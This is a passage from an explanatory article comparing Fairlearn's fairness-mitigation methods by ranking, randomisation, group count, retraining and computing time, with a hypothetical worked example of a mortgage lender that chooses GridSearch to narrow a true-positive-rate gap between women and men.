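Some institutions need a ranking because the number of people they can select changes from month to month. ExponentiatedGradient suits them poorly because it gives many people the same selection probability. GridSearch and adversarial training can return graded scores. But a GridSearch model learns from reweighted and relabeled data, so its score does not estimate the chance of repayment. A lender that sets interest rates by risk needs a separate model for that. The fairness constraint also applies only at the cutoff used in training. A gap that is small when the model selects half the applicants may be large when it selects only the top 5%.

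ThresholdOptimizer changes only the decisions, not the original scores. If a clinic fills its places from the top of a list ranked by those scores, the thresholds have no effect. The clinic would instead have to fill a set share of places from each group, which means openly treating people differently by group.

If random decisions are unacceptable, GridSearch is the simpler reduction to use. ThresholdOptimizer may not be suitable either, because it can randomize predictions, particularly for equalized odds. If only ExponentiatedGradient reduces the disparity to the required level, the team can make the resulting classifier deterministic and measure the disparity again.

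The number of groups often reverses that preference. GridSearch is practical for two or three groups under demographic parity and two under equalized odds, while ExponentiatedGradient can handle more. No method compensates for having very few records in a group. ThresholdOptimizer is especially vulnerable to this problem because it fits each group's threshold to that group's own records. If a team can't merge groups or collect more data, it can report the disparity without trying to correct it.

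### Retraining and computing time

A buyer of a finished model may be unable to retrain it. *Repairing without Retraining* (2019) gives the example of a hospital that buys a model for predicting readmissions. The model had equal true positive rates for men and women on the seller's data but not on the hospital's, and the hospital may have no access to the training records. Of Fairlearn's methods, only ThresholdOptimizer can help, and only where the law allows treating men and women differently. The paper proposes another repair, subject to the same legal limit, that changes predictions only for the group on which the model performs worse. This repair benefits that group on average, which gives its members a reason to disclose their group.

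Computing time is the last consideration because it rarely determines the choice of method unless the base classifier is a large neural network. The Alan Turing Institute's *Exponentiated Gradient Reduction* lists slow convergence and repeated training among the method's limitations. It also says the guarantees require "convex base learners", which is not quite right, since logistic regression is convex and can still fail to find the best model.

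The table compares the five methods on these tests. The criteria come from Fairlearn's own list.

| Test | ExponentiatedGradient | GridSearch | ThresholdOptimizer | CorrelationRemover | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | All six | All six | Demographic parity, equalized odds, true or false positive rate parity | None directly; removes linear correlation | Demographic parity, equalized odds |
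| Needs the sensitive feature for each decision | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gives a usable ranking | Coarse | Yes, if the base classifier gives scores | Only the original, uncorrected one | Yes | Yes |
| Random decisions | Usually | No | Sometimes | No | No |
| Many groups | Suitable | Impractical | Suitable if each group is large | Suitable | Possible, with more tuning |
| Model can't be retrained | Unusable | Unusable | Usable | Unusable | Unusable |
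| Training needed | Often dozens of runs, in sequence | One run per setting, in parallel | None beyond the original model | One ordinary run | One run of two neural networks |

CorrelationRemover is a poor choice for a team with a specific fairness criterion, because removing linear correlation from the inputs doesn't bound any disparity in the predictions. A flexible model such as boosted trees can still pick up nonlinear patterns that reveal the group. Adversarial training mainly suits teams that already use neural networks. It has a setting for how strongly to pursue parity but none for the maximum disparity allowed, so the team has to try different values until the disparity is acceptable.

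### Evidence that the best method varies

Readers can use a table like this to rule out methods, but not to predict which of the rest will work best on a given data set. In *FairSelect*, Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian (2026) tested 12 mitigation techniques, including exponentiated gradient, with seven kinds of model. They applied the techniques alone and in combination, and measured gaps across four groups formed by race and sex.

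On artificial data sets, each generated with a bias that one of the techniques should correct, single techniques narrowed the equalized-odds gap by an average of 1.8 points and combinations by 3.3. The second test used the records of 11,160 people with atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, to predict who would have a stroke within two years. Only 22.3% of the runs with a single technique narrowed the gap, and on average it grew by 7 points. Combinations narrowed it in 26.2% of runs, but on average it grew by 16 points. None of the configurations listed as best used exponentiated gradient.

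The choice of model mattered at least as much as the mitigation. Without mitigation, XGBoost and a random forest both had an AUC of 0.824, but their equalized-odds gaps were 0.500 and 0.063, respectively. Switching from XGBoost to the random forest would have removed most of the gap and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points.

The test was hard because the models learned from patients in six states and were tested on patients from five others in later years, among whom strokes were twice as common. The groups were also small. If Black patients had strokes at the overall rate, the test set contained about 100 strokes among them, or roughly 50 for each sex. The plain decision tree had a gap of 1.000, meaning that some rate was 0% in one group and 100% in another, which is hard to explain unless the underlying counts were tiny. One listed success also looks like an error. The paper reports that a combination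 cut the gap of a support vector machine by 0.362, but its baseline figure implies a cut of 0.036.

So the exact percentages deserve little weight, and one clinical task can't establish how often mitigation fails elsewhere. The study does justify including several unmitigated models among the candidates, which takes little extra work, and keeping one of them if mitigation doesn't improve on it.

### One lender's choice from start to finish

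Suppose a US mortgage lender has records of 50,000 past loans. It recorded applicants' sex because the reporting law requires it, but it can't use sex to decide applications. Its current boosted-tree model approves 84% of the women and 90% of the men who go on to repay. The lender has checked for missing features and faulty labels and found nothing that explains the gap. Its lawyers have accepted the use of applicants' sex to train a model.

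The lender chooses true positive rate parity as its fairness criterion because it is concerned about refusing women who would repay. Under demographic parity, loans to women who default would also count as progress. Equalized odds would add a requirement that approval rates be equal for men and women who default, but there are few defaulters, so the lender decides to measure any difference in those rates without constraining it.

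**Tolerance.** It sets a limit of 3 points between women and men. Among 3,600 women who would repay, each point is 36 women.

The lender can't use ThresholdOptimizer or CorrelationRemover because both need the applicant's sex for each decision. ExponentiatedGradient is unsuitable because its predictions are randomized and the lender must give a reason for each refusal. Adversarial training would require replacing the boosted trees with a neural network. That leaves GridSearch, which needs only a one-dimensional grid here.

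The lender puts 30,000 loans in a training set, 10,000 in a validation set and 10,000 in a test set. GridSearch minimizes the plain error rate, but a default costs the lender eight times as much as turning away a good borrower, so the lender includes each defaulted loan in the training set eight times. The copies don't affect true positive rates, which depend only on borrowers who repaid. The lender tries 21 GridSearch settings between −0.5 and 0.5, including zero, which reproduces the current model. It also tries a lower cutoff for everybody.

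The validation set contains 3,600 women and 5,400 men who repaid, and 400 women and 600 men who defaulted. The table shows five of the 22 candidates. Cost is per 1,000 applications, where turning away one good borrower counts as 1.

| Model | Repayers approved, women and men | Gap | Defaulters approved, women and men | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 84% and 90% | 6 points | 40% and 45% | 456 |
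| Lower cutoff for everybody | 90% and 93.5% | 3.5 points | 52% and 56% | 506 |
| GridSearch, mild | 87% and 89% | 2 points | 45% and 44% | 461 |
| GridSearch, medium | 87.5% and 88.5% | 1 point | 47% and 43.5% | 466 |
| GridSearch, strong | 88% and 88% | 0 points | 49% and 43% | 471 |

The lender picks the medium model, although the mild model has the lowest cost among those with a measured gap under the 3-point limit. With this many borrowers, a 95% interval for the gap extends about 1.4 points either way, so the mild model's true gap could be above 3 points even though its measured gap is 2. To keep the whole interval within the limit, the lender needs a measured gap of at most 1.6 points, which the medium model has.

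Compared with the current model, the medium one approves 126 more women who repay and 81 fewer men who repay. It also approves 28 more women who default and 9 fewer men who default. The gap closes mainly because more women are approved, but some of those women will lose their homes. The lender has to decide whether to accept that harm, which the gap doesn't measure.

Before opening the test set, the lender trains the medium setting with ten random seeds. Suppose the validation gap ranges from 0.4 to 1.7 points, and 5% of applicants would get different decisions depending on the seed. The lender averages the ten scores and applies one cutoff, so that no decision depends on a single seed. The averaged model again has a gap of about 1 point on the validation set. Retraining on ten resampled versions of the training data gives a wider range of gaps, but none exceeds 3 points.

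On the test set, which has the same makeup, the averaged model approves 3,143 of the 3,600 women who repaid (87.3%) and 4,785 of the 5,400 men who repaid (88.6%). The gap is 1.3 points, with a 95% interval from −0.1 to 2.7, so the model passes. Among defaulters, it approves 190 of 400 women (47.5%) and 262 of 600 men (43.7%). This 3.8-point gap favors women, but its margin of error is 6.3 points, so the test set is too small to show whether the gap is real.

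**Written reason.** The lender files a short record with the code and the results:

The bank compared 22 candidate models. Its previous model approved 84% of the women and 90% of the men who repaid. The new model narrows that gap to 1.3 percentage points on separate test loans (95% interval −0.1 to 2.7) and raises the cost of errors by about 2%. A lower cutoff for everybody would have raised the cost by 11% and left a gap of 3.5 points. The bank used applicants' sex in training and testing but does not use it in decisions. All these figures come from people who received loans, so the bank does not know how the model would treat people it refused in the past.

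That last limitation also affects monitoring, because the lender can't recalculate the true positive rates for new applicants. It can still track approval rates by sex each month and default rates among approved borrowers as they become known, and reconsider its decision if either changes sharply.

If the lawyers had objected to using sex in training, the lender could still have trained a range of ordinary models with different features and settings, measured each one's gap, and chosen among those with acceptable costs. Sex would then have influenced only the choice among finished models. That might still count as disparate treatment on a strict reading, but the lender would at least have learned whether a less discriminatory model was available without a fairness constraint.
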